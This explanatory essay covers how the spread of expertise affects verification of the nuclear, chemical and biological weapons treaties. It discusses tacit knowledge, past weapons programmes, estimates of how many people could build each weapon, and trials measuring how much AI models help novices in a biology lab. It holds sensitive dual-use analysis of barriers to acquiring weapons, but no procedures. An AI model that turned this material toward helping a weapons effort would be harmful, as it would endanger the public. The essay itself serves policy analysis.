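# How the spread of expertise shaped the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons bans

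## What a verification system has to establish

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state complies with a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets only five of its members keep nuclear weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans weapons made from germs and toxins, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans weapons made from poisonous chemicals. A government could break any of the three in secret, but only the nuclear and chemical treaties have inspectors. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna measure uranium and plutonium, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visit chemical plants.

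No inspectorate can promise to detect every violation. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets more modest aims for safeguards, the agency's checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Inspectors should give other governments credible, though not absolute, assurance that a state is keeping its commitments, and the risk of early detection should deter a state that is considering breaking them. The agency concedes that it cannot really quantify deterrence, and expects only that it increases with the ability to detect violations.

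### Correct and complete declarations

Inspectors usually start from a declaration, a state's formal statement of the materials, sites or activities that a treaty covers. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the state should have declared. Suppose a government declares one store containing 400 kilograms of enriched uranium, and inspectors weigh the contents and confirm the figure. Fifty kilometres away, in a secret building, technicians are enriching another 30 kilograms for a bomb. The declaration is correct but incomplete. If the government had instead taken the 30 kilograms from the store without changing its records, the declaration would have been incorrect, and inspectors would have found the shortfall when they weighed the contents.

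An inspector checking correctness knows where to go and what number to expect, while one checking completeness has to look for undeclared material and activities without knowing where they might be. Some cases fall in between. One of the IAEA's standing objectives is to detect the misuse of declared sites, such as a state putting undeclared uranium into a declared reactor to make plutonium. Inspectors then know where to look, but the material isn't in the state's records.

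For about twenty years the IAEA worked mostly on correctness. Laura Rockwood, a former lawyer at the agency, describes in *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2014) how inspectors assessed each facility separately and did not try to establish whether a state had undeclared material elsewhere. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 exposed the flaw. Over the next two years the agency's governing bodies confirmed that it had to check completeness too, and the IAEA (2013) still described this as its right and obligation.

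Some member states disagree, arguing among other things that inspectors may follow up signs of undeclared material but may not look for them. Rockwood calls this argument disingenuous, since people who do not look for a thing are unlikely to find it. Hans Blix, who headed the agency when the Iraqi programme was discovered, had answered it in 1995 with the old joke about a man who looks for his key under a street lamp because the light is better there, though he lost it somewhere else.

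A more serious objection is that nobody can prove a negative. Blix accepted this, and so did the agency when it reported on Iraq to the United Nations Security Council in 2003. Its inspectors had searched for signs of a revived nuclear programme, found none, and correctly concluded, with a high degree of confidence, that Iraq had not restarted one. But their confidence was limited by their access and the breadth of their search. Any finding of completeness is a judgement with the same limits, though a measurement can be enough to establish correctness.

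### What a programme needs, and what inspectors can watch

A government that wants nuclear, chemical or biological weapons needs know-how, materials, equipment, sites, and an organisation to fund, co-ordinate and conceal the work. The difficulty of getting these varies enormously by weapon. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a December 1993 background paper for the US Congress, puts the cheapest open route to one nuclear bomb a year at about $200 million, and a larger secret programme at 10 to 50 times that, with no assurance of success. A substantial chemical arsenal, with hundreds of tons of agent, would cost tens of millions of dollars, and a large biological arsenal might cost less than $10 million.

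Much of the gap comes from the materials the weapons require. Nuclear weapons need fissile material, which is plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and the office judged that obtaining it was the greatest single obstacle for most countries. Below a minimum quantity there is no explosion, whereas a small amount of a chemical or biological agent does less harm than a large one. Because biological agents grow, a producer can make large amounts from a freeze-dried seed culture in days or weeks. A few kilograms can also matter militarily, so a programme need not keep a large stockpile that could be found.

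Know-how is harder to pin down because it comes in several forms. Some is published, such as the basic mechanism of a nuclear weapon or the standard ways to make known nerve agents and grow known germs. Some is written down but secret, such as the nuclear powers' detailed designs and test results. Some is tacit knowledge, the kind of skill that surgeons and welders learn by practice or from one another and that written instructions do not convey. A spy who copied a secret file would get the designs but not the tacit knowledge behind them. To get that, a programme has to hire someone who has the skill or work through the failures itself.

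The Office of Technology Assessment describes something close to tacit knowledge, without using the term, when it discusses veterans of the Soviet nuclear programme. It argues that a few of them could speed up another country's work considerably, mainly by steering it away from designs that would never function. Iraq's chemical programme may offer another example. Methods for making nerve agents were in the open literature, but Iraq still had trouble with one step in making tabun and produced poor-quality sarin. A shortage of tacit knowledge could explain these problems, although bad equipment or haste could also have caused them.

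Of these needs, the obvious one for inspectors to watch is a chokepoint, something scarce and visible enough to monitor. It must also be hard to replace, or the programme will find a way round it. And inspectors must be able to tell its use in weapons from its use in peaceful work, or finding it will not prove that a weapons programme exists.

Many plausible candidates fail at least one condition. Supercomputers were scarce and conspicuous in the 1980s, but a country can design a first-generation nuclear weapon without one, so strict export limits would have achieved little. Corrosion-resistant reactors and pipes are a useful sign of nerve-agent production, but a government can use ordinary steel instead and replace it as it corrodes. The nerve agent itself is distinctive enough because it has almost no civil use, but inspectors need extensive access to a plant to be sure of taking the right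 samples.

Verification systems most often fail to meet the last condition because of dual use. A technology, material or skill has dual use when it has both peaceful and weapons applications. Fermenters that make vaccines can also make anthrax. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a multipurpose plant producing organophosphorus pesticides could switch to nerve agents within weeks or months. Research on a germ weapon requires the same laboratory techniques as research on a vaccine against it. An inspector can establish what such a facility is capable of, but cannot infer its owners' intentions from that alone.

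Nuclear technology is also dual-use, since a reactor that generates electricity makes plutonium too. Even so, fissile material comes closer than anything else to meeting all four conditions. It is scarce, every nuclear bomb needs it, and producing it creates many detectable signs. And because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to place all their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards, an unsafeguarded plant in one of those countries is itself strong evidence of a weapons programme. (Naval propulsion is an exception, because safeguards do not cover permitted military uses.) A state can still hide fissile material. Inspectors and intelligence agencies missed a large part of Iraq's programme, including uranium enrichment equipment that Iraq later buried in the desert. Newer enrichment methods, such as advanced gas centrifuges, also fit into smaller buildings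 that are harder to spot from a distance.

Inspectors also have reason not to rely on a chokepoint alone, even a good one. In its discussion of chemical weapons, the office warned that a cheat who knows where inspectors are looking can put all his effort into defeating them there. It preferred to combine declarations, inspections and other information, so that a cheat would have to beat every one of them. A chokepoint can therefore help inspectors decide where to begin, but they still need to look elsewhere.

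### The three treaties side by side

| Treaty | What it bans | Who checks | What states declare | What inspectors inspect | What role people play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968, in force 1970) | Making or acquiring nuclear weapons, for all members but five; the five may not hand them over or help others to get them | IAEA | Nuclear material in peaceful use and the facilities that hold it | Declared material and facilities, plus a search for signs of undeclared ones | The treaty has no provision for tracking experts |
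| Biological Weapons Convention (1972, in force 1975) | Developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring biological weapons | No agency; members consult one another or complain to the Security Council | Nothing under the treaty text; members later agreed to exchange some data | Nothing | No formal role, though defectors exposed the Soviet programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993, in force 1997) | Developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons; members must destroy their stocks | OPCW | Weapons stocks, former weapons plants, and industrial sites that handle listed chemicals | Declared sites as a matter of routine; any site if another member demands it | Inspectors may interview plant staff |

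Of the three treaties, only the nuclear one treats its members unequally. Article III obliges only the states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which cover all nuclear material in peaceful use on a state's territory (text on the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office). The IAEA's inspectors apply these safeguards largely by keeping accounts of the material and checking them.

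The two later treaties apply the same ban to all parties, and both define what is banned by its purpose. *Freeing the World of Chemical Weapons* (Thränert and Tucker, 2007) explains that the chemical negotiators did this because laboratories keep discovering new toxic compounds, so any fixed list of banned weapons would soon be out of date. The convention therefore covers every toxic chemical except those that a state holds for permitted purposes, in types and quantities consistent with those purposes. Rissanen's *The Biological Weapons Convention* notes that the biological ban also uses purpose to separate prohibited items from permitted ones.

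From there the two diverge completely. The chemical treaty's verification procedures run to some 200 pages, according to the preface to Thränert and Tucker's study. Routine inspections are based on lists of named chemicals. They are co-operative visits to declared sites, and the OPCW says its teams do not take an investigative approach. A member that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection at short notice anywhere on another member's territory, and the other member may not refuse. On paper, this is a strong tool for checking whether declarations are complete. Ten years after the treaty took effect, however, Thränert and Tucker were still urging governments to start using it.

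The biological treaty, which has 189 members according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* page, lets members consult one another under Article V and complain to the Security Council under Article VI. An attempt to add a protocol with inspections failed. In 1986 members agreed to exchange information about high-risk laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but Rissanen reports that only a third of them had sent any by March 1991.

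These arrangements use people mainly as witnesses. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets inspectors question any member of a plant's staff, but only with government representatives present, who may object to a question as irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the question goes to the government in writing. For biological weapons, where equipment and material reveal so little, the Office of Technology Assessment thought that monitoring would have to rely especially on agents, defectors and whistleblowers. This kind of people-based verification does not require keeping track of everyone who has a dangerous skill, because one trustworthy insider may be enough to expose a programme even in a field with a hundred thousand practitioners.

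### The claim about expertise

A common explanation for the differences between the treaties is that expertise was scarcer in some fields than in others. On this account, few people knew how to build a nuclear weapon, so governments could monitor a small number of targets. Chemists and microbiologists were too numerous and widespread to watch, so negotiators settled for declarations and site visits for chemical weapons, and for no verification of the biological ban. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from the same three arrangements for international agreements on artificial intelligence. If the supply of experts really determined what was possible, designers of a new agreement would need to start by counting the experts in their field.

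But the explanation does not separate the scarcity of experts from the scarcity of material. Both were scarce in the nuclear case, so the success of nuclear monitoring does not show which scarcity made it possible. The treaty's wording favours material. Its safeguards apply to uranium, plutonium and thorium, and it contains nothing about tracking physicists. If anything, it encourages expertise to spread, since Article IV commits members to the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes, as does Article X of the biological convention. Any argument that the scarcity of experts made monitoring possible therefore has to rest on an indirect effect.

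Fissile material is scarce partly because it is difficult to make, and it is difficult to make partly because few teams have mastered the processes. One could therefore argue that a shortage of skilled people kept the number of plants low enough for inspectors to measure what was in them, even though inspectors never kept a list of those people. The effects of skill and material could then be distinguished only over time. If skill was what mattered, nuclear verification should have become harder as training spread. If the material mattered in its own right, because the plants that produce it are large and expensive, the spread of training should have made much less difference.

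Widespread expertise, the other half of the claim, cannot by itself explain why the chemical treaty has an inspectorate with the right to go anywhere and the biological treaty has none. As the table shows, the Office of Technology Assessment rated both the chemists and chemical engineers needed for a chemical programme and the microbiologists needed for a biological one as widely available.

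## The know-how that written instructions leave out

A country with thousands of trained chemists or microbiologists may still have nobody with the tacit knowledge to make a weapon work. The missing detail can be very small. Nature's editorial *A little knowledge* (2014) describes physicists in Moscow who for about twenty years reported measurements of sapphire that British and American laboratories could not reproduce. The Russians had published that they greased the fibres holding the sapphire, but not that one of them sometimes did so by running the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. When the Western groups did something similar, they got similar results.

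The best evidence on how much weapons depend on details like this one comes from nuclear weapons, partly because an American weapons laboratory once ran an experiment on the question.

### A bomb designed from public sources

In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California asked two physicists with new PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon without using any secrets. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. American analysts were worried about the "Nth country", the next state to get the bomb, and the Nth Country Experiment tested how far such a state could get with published literature. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified US records, the physicists could use the laboratory's computers for unclassified work but communicated with the supervising committee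 only in writing, so that no one's reaction could reveal that they were on the right track.

The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work took about three. After Dobson and Selden's last briefing at Livermore, James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told them that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of the Hiroshima explosion. Dobson and Selden had picked the harder of the two basic types of bomb, partly because it was the more interesting problem, and admitted that they could have finished the other much sooner. Two Livermore reviewers commented that a real government might have cared more about speed. A hurried team may therefore have needed less than three years.

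The report on the Nth Country Experiment attracted a lot of attention when the government declassified it in 2003. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, explains that this was because an official study from the 1960s had found that essentially no secrets remained in the design of nuclear weapons.

That finding is about design. Dobson and Selden's plans were apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to follow, but no one made the plutonium, machined the parts or assembled the weapon, and the "test" in April 1967 was hypothetical. They assumed that their imaginary country had explosives plants, workshops, and a reactor with processing plants to supply the plutonium. An appendix to their report estimated that the plutonium facilities would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff, and called this the major expense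 of the weapon.

Frank suggested that not just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The verdict on their design is also hard to check. The Nuclear Museum notes that some experts doubted the pair's confidence, but censors have blacked out so much of the reviewers' critique that its objections are unclear.

### From a design to a working weapon

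Livermore's first weapons designers had known far more than Dobson and Selden. They had access to the written knowledge of Los Alamos, the older American weapons laboratory, but their first two test devices, in 1953, fizzled. The first left its tower standing. In *The Less Apparent Component*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, Dennis takes this as evidence that documents are not enough. It is decent evidence, though the designers were also trying unusual materials, and a more cautious design might have worked the first time.

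Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists at Edinburgh, make the fullest version of the argument in a 1995 article that MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines*. They begin with the original bomb project. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of the surprises came from physics, but most of the extra work was engineering that the physicists had assumed would be routine, such as handling unfamiliar metals and making parts more precisely than anyone had needed before.

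MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then the designers had decades of test results and enormous computer programs to work with. But they insisted that the programs only approximated reality, and that deciding whether a small change to a design mattered took judgement. They said people acquired this judgement by working beside older designers and by comparing their own predictions with test results. Dennis estimates that an excellent astrophysicist would need about ten years of this apprenticeship.

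The designers had an interest in stressing tacit knowledge. Most of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and if people can learn the craft only through testing, that is a good reason to keep testing. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi saw this problem and looked for people with a different interest. The minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, did not claim that the programs were sufficient. This answers most of the concern about bias, but MacKenzie and Spinardi also point out that nearly all these people had designed sophisticated weapons, and a crude one might require much less judgement.

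Their remaining evidence comes from countries that built a bomb after the Americans, some of them with a great deal of help.

| Programme | Began | First explosion | Design help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A diagram and detailed description from a spy |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote from memory |
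| France | 1955 | 1960 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Some data that departing Soviet designers left behind |

Written instructions were not enough to build a nuclear weapon quickly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet programme a description of the American bomb, but copying it took four years, slightly longer than developing the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, said that his scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The British had both documents and experienced people, but they took five years and ended up with a different design because so many practical problems came up. American officials said that China later gave Pakistan a proven design, which Pakistan apparently still needed several years to master.

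These histories cannot show that scarce skill, rather than scarce material, held countries back. Each of these countries had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium while it worked on the bomb, so nobody can tell how long design and assembly would have taken with the material already in hand. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede this. They also concede that the first tests by other countries all seem to have succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with the view that bomb-making is a craft passed from master to apprentice. The histories still support a more modest claim, that a stolen or donated design saved much less work than its recipients had hoped.

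Iraq comes a little closer to showing that building a bomb takes know-how that written instructions leave out. Its nuclear programme had money, trained scientists, a thorough collection of published research and much equipment bought from Western companies, but by 1991 it had produced at least five primitive designs without settling on a practical one. MacKenzie and Spinardi, drawing on what inspectors found after the Gulf War, blame a lack of skilled staff. But Iraq was also short of fissile material, because Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981, which left it the harder job of enriching uranium. It also probably wanted a bomb small enough for a missile.

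MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if part of the knowledge exists only in people, it can be lost when they die, and nuclear weapons could to some extent be "uninvented". A state that had neither designed nor tested a weapon for a generation would have to relearn much of what the scientists at Los Alamos learned. The knowledge could even be lost by accident, if testing stopped and the experienced designers retired.

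They did not think the loss would be complete. Everybody would still know that a bomb is possible, which the first designers did not know, and civil nuclear power would keep many of the related skills alive. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of the argument, Mackenzie and Spinardi added that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, has since treated the loss of skill as one part of a larger process in which a state dismantles the whole network of materials, institutions and expertise behind its weapons.

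Dennis's position is easier to defend than the idea that weapons can be uninvented. He calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, because a programme without it will fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but a government with enough time and money will eventually succeed, as North Korea did. Dennis thinks Iran was trying to buy the missing skill when it reportedly brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist.

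### Germ weapons and a sect that tried both

Biology has no equivalent of the Nth Country Experiment, and the case that craft matters there too rests mostly on a handful of past programmes. Kathleen Vogel examined the synthesis of poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, which a New York laboratory announced in 2002 and many people took as proof that anyone could now make a virus. She found that the work relied on a delicate preparation that the laboratory's staff had learned through long practice. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts more weight on organisation. Scientists solve practical problems by working together for years and sharing their failures, which is hard to do in a secret programme that separates them into sealed compartments. In her account, even the huge Soviet programme struggled with this.

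James Revill and Catherine Jefferson, two British researchers, accept that tacit knowledge may be an important limit on what unskilled people can do with new biology, according to Nature's summary of their 2014 paper. But they argue that this knowledge is becoming more available, because better communications let scientists record and share what they once had to show one another in person. On their view, evidence from the 1980s may therefore be of little use in judging the 2020s.

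The closest thing to a direct comparison between biology and chemistry is the case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that pursued both biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s, under the same leader and with plenty of money and a number of scientifically trained members. Its biological weapons failed. Its attempts to spread botulinum toxin had no known effect, and nobody is known to have fallen ill after it sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a Tokyo building in 1993. Genetic analysis later matched the bacteria to a harmless strain used in vaccines. The sect's chemists, however, made the nerve agent sarin, which it used to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

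Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members of Aum Shinrikyo for a 2011 Center for a New American Security study, and concluded that the sect had found chemical weapons easier to make than biological ones. The case supports that conclusion, but it also shows how hard it is to separate lack of skill from other causes of failure. The sect used a harmless strain because it failed to obtain the right material or to recognise the wrong one, and better laboratory technique would not have fixed that. Its chemists also had serious trouble. The factory built to make sarin by the ton never worked properly, and the sarin used on the subway was impure and crudely released. Iraq had also struggled with the quality of its nerve agents, despite having a state's resources. Even so, the poorly made agents killed people in both cases.

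### Kits, services and basic skills

The main argument against a lasting barrier is that laboratories keep turning skills into products. Dennis cites the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. In its early days, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Now a laboratory buys a machine and trains its staff to use it. Companies also sell custom DNA and many other services, so a customer can skip some steps.

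In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, complain that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from holding a pipette to diagnosing a failure that no manual describes. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose new kinds of failure takes years. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022, and thousands of students, some still at school, enter a genetic engineering competition every year. Because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills, the three argue, a lack of laboratory experience offers little protection against them.

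The distinction is useful, and critics of the tacit knowledge argument are right that pipetting was never much of an obstacle. But the conclusion depends on basic skills being sufficient, and the number of biology graduates does not show that they are. A kit replaces the skill needed for one step, but someone still has to choose the steps, put them in order and notice when a result is wrong. Aum's anthrax shows that people with scientific training can miss something fundamental. Iraq's nuclear purchases did not give it the experience to use them well.

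### What happened when novices tried

AI models have made this dispute more urgent because a model might supply the judgement that a kit lacks. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether a beginner could turn answers like these into a working experiment.

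Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied this question in a randomised trial. They recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates and all with little or no laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet but not AI, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Participants worked alone. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

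The tasks used a harmless virus to model the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core stages: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

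Hong and colleagues also measured success on each task, time taken and progress through intermediate steps, and here the AI group did slightly better. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner and got further through most of the procedures. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because hand skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

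The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial could not detect a moderate effect. Its main result therefore does not prove that AI made no difference. Statistically, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6 times. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a commentary from the group that ran the trial, says that the result gives some confidence that there was not a large effect. That is reasonable if "large" means a tripling, but the result does not rule out a doubling, which would also matter. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which a real programme would have to do, and participants never had to join the separate tasks into one continuous project.

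More than half of the group without AI taught themselves to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. This is good evidence for Jia and colleagues' claim about basic skills. The very low completion rate for the whole sequence at first looked like equally good evidence for the opposing view.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans complicated that reading in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). With colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In the DNA task, participants first had to select the right pieces from a collection, which is done on a computer and needs no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had requested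 several and then used the wrong combination. Only 29 went into their last attempt with the right pieces and a suitable method, and 12 of them succeeded.

That is a 41% success rate at the bench, compared with the 21% implied by the earlier count. The higher figure may overstate people's skill, since those who chose the right pieces were perhaps more capable overall. Still, bad advice from the models clearly explains some of the failures that observers had attributed to inexperience. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The null result therefore applies to the models of mid-2025 and may no longer hold.

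Later evidence is limited. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience attempted longer coding tasks. Scale Labs, which took part in the study, reports that novices with AI consistently beat those with only internet search, and beat trained experts on several of the tests. *Novice Uplift?*, a sceptical commentary, points out that the headline fourfold improvement in accuracy was a rise from 5% to 17%, so most answers were still wrong.

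*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a hands-on pilot at Los Alamos in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to alter bacteria so that they would produce a small protein fragment. The pilot tested whether such trials are practical as much as it tested AI. No hands-on trial on the scale of Hong and colleagues' appears to have used the stronger models of 2026. The experience of professional scientists may hint at what such a trial would find. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which researchers used AI heavily but got less help from it in the laboratory. Better models could remove the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found and still be less helpful in the laboratory than elsewhere.

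Even a strongly positive trial would not settle how dangerous the change was. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat trial found a fivefold improvement. They evidently thought laboratory skill was only one of the obstacles.

### Which know-how spreads most easily

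The know-how to build a nuclear bomb, rather than just design one, has almost certainly spread less easily than know-how for chemical or biological weapons. By 1967, three young physicists had shown that library research was enough to design a bomb, but every well-documented programme needed a large organisation and years of practical work. It remains unknown how much of that time went on acquiring skill and how much on producing plutonium or uranium.

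Basic biological skills are probably easier to acquire than basic chemical or nuclear ones. More than half of a group of novices learned a supposedly difficult one from the internet in a few weeks. But the ability to make a weapon that works has so far spread more easily in chemistry than in biology. Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo both made poor-quality nerve agents that still killed people, while Aum's biological weapons are not known to have harmed anyone.

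That ranking of chemistry above biology deserves only moderate confidence. It rests largely on one sect's failure thirty years ago, before most of today's kits and services existed and long before anyone could ask an AI model what had gone wrong. Successful secret programmes are also less likely to appear in the record than failed or exposed ones. If the order has changed since, biology is most likely to have moved up.

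## How many people could build each kind of weapon, and what governments did about them

An estimate of how many people can build a weapon depends mostly on who counts as able to build one. In 1992 Robert Gallucci, then a senior official at the US State Department, gave several estimates for the former Soviet nuclear programme. He thought that probably no more than 100 to 200 people knew the whole process well enough to direct a weapons programme. Some thousands could design or make part of a weapon, such as the explosives or the electrical components. Adding the people who produced fissile material brought the total to tens of thousands, and with support staff it approached 100,000. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, quotes these figures alongside a CIA estimate that 900,000 people in the former Soviet Union had clearance to work with nuclear weapons.

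### Three tiers of expertise

Much of the confusion about how many people could build these weapons comes from mixing up three groups. Veterans have done the weapons work. Adjacent specialists have not, but could do it after some retraining, as a pesticide chemist might learn to make nerve agents. The parent profession includes everyone with the general training, such as all chemists or all microbiologists.

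A rough count of veterans starts with a workforce and multiplies it by two shares:

*veterans = workforce × share with the relevant specialism × share of those specialists with hands-on weapons experience*

Without the last share, the formula gives the number of specialists in the workforce, including those who have never worked on a weapon. Without either share, it gives the size of the workforce, which may be one organisation or a whole profession.

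The Soviet nuclear complex is a convenient example because officials published some of the numbers. The CIA's figure of 900,000 people with clearances can stand in for the workforce. Russia's Ministry for Atomic Energy, which inherited the complex, reported that 16.5% of its staff worked in science, and that can stand in for the share of the workforce with the relevant specialism. The share of those scientists with hands-on weapons experience is a guess, so the low case assumes 1% and the high case 10%.

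| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce with clearance | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Share working in science | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| Scientists | 148,500 | 148,500 |
| Share with hands-on weapons experience (assumed) | 1% | 10% |
| Veterans | about 1,500 | about 15,000 |

The two answers differ tenfold because of a single guess. The number of scientists is also uncertain, since the 900,000 included military personnel and the ministry also employed people in civil nuclear power. The choice of tier matters even more, because counting all 148,500 scientists instead of only the veterans would make the answer 10 to 100 times as large. Including physicists and engineers outside the complex would add many more people.

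Official estimates from the time cover much the same range. The CIA thought that 2,000 people knew weapon design in detail and that 3,000 to 5,000 had advanced skills in producing fissile material. In November 1992 Archie Hamilton, a British defence minister, told Parliament that 10,000 to 15,000 former Soviet scientists had some knowledge of nuclear weapons production, but that only 2,000 to 3,000 had access to the most sensitive information (Hansard 1992). The two governments agreed fairly well about the size of the core group, but they may have shared intelligence, and Hamilton did not explain how officials had arrived at his numbers.

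The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup* cites Senate testimony by the CIA's director, Robert Gates, for the largest figure, nearly a million people involved in producing nuclear weapons. Even this figure had more than one meaning, because a soldier who guarded warheads would have needed clearance but did not produce anything.

### South Africa's 400

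The count is firmer for South Africa, where a researcher studied the nuclear weapons programme's personnel. The country built a handful of nuclear weapons in the 1980s and then dismantled them. The University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007) puts the programme's staff at about 70 in the early 1980s and about 230 when it ended in 1989, of whom only about half worked directly on nuclear explosives or weapons. About 400 people took part at some point between 1970 and 1993.

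The total of 400 is an estimate. The researcher had 295 names, sent questionnaires to 272 people and got 125 back. Seven came from people who had joined too late to work on the explosives, which left 118. The researcher then scaled up the number of respondents who had worked there in each year, and got peaks of 80 for the early phase and 223 for the later one. These are close to the reported figures of 70 and 230, but the scaling already assumed a total of 400, which makes the match less reassuring.

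About a quarter of respondents (25.9%) said that they had acquired skills so specific to the programme that they became obsolete when it ended. Applied to 400 people, that share gives about 100 veterans in a strict sense. Because people chose whether to reply, the study uses a cautious formula for the margin of error. The margin here is about 11 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 60 to 150 veterans. Respondents also had a reason to exaggerate, since some staff had cited their special skills when asking for more severance pay.

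Most of the others did jobs that exist in any arms factory. Just over half of the respondents had degrees and 11% had doctorates. At the weapons plant, mechanical and electrical engineers far outnumbered physicists. Secrecy rules also limited staff to the information their own work required.

The study's count of 400 people covers the division that designed the explosive device and the plant that built the weapons, but not the corporation that enriched the uranium. A government that watched all 400 would therefore have missed Johan Meyer, the only South African the study connects with illicit nuclear trade. Meyer resigned from the corporation in 1980, set up a business that supplied it with pipework, and later became involved with the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold enrichment technology to other countries.

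### Chemical and biological programmes

*Toxic Archipelago* (Smithson 1999), a Stimson Center study, reports that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed about 65,000 people. About 15,000 worked at military sites, 40,000 in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and 10,000 on diseases of crops and livestock. About 9,000 of the Biopreparat staff were key scientists and engineers. A US official told Smithson that the Soviet nuclear community numbered 50,000 to 60,000, evidently a much narrower count than the CIA's 900,000. By the official's count, the biological programme was slightly larger than the nuclear one.

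Most of what outsiders know about these numbers comes from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, who moved to the United States. Smithson relied mainly on his book. *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits programmes for the US Congress, gives a similar total of 60,000, but this does not independently confirm Smithson's figure because Alibek was the source for both.

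An official in Moscow who helped run grants for former weapons scientists also gave the auditors a narrower estimate. The official thought there might be as many as 5,000 senior biological weapons scientists who posed a significant risk, and another 10,000 people with relevant skills. The official had dealt with more than 30 of the institutes, but at least 15 others had never received a grant, and the Russian military's own institutes were closed to Americans.

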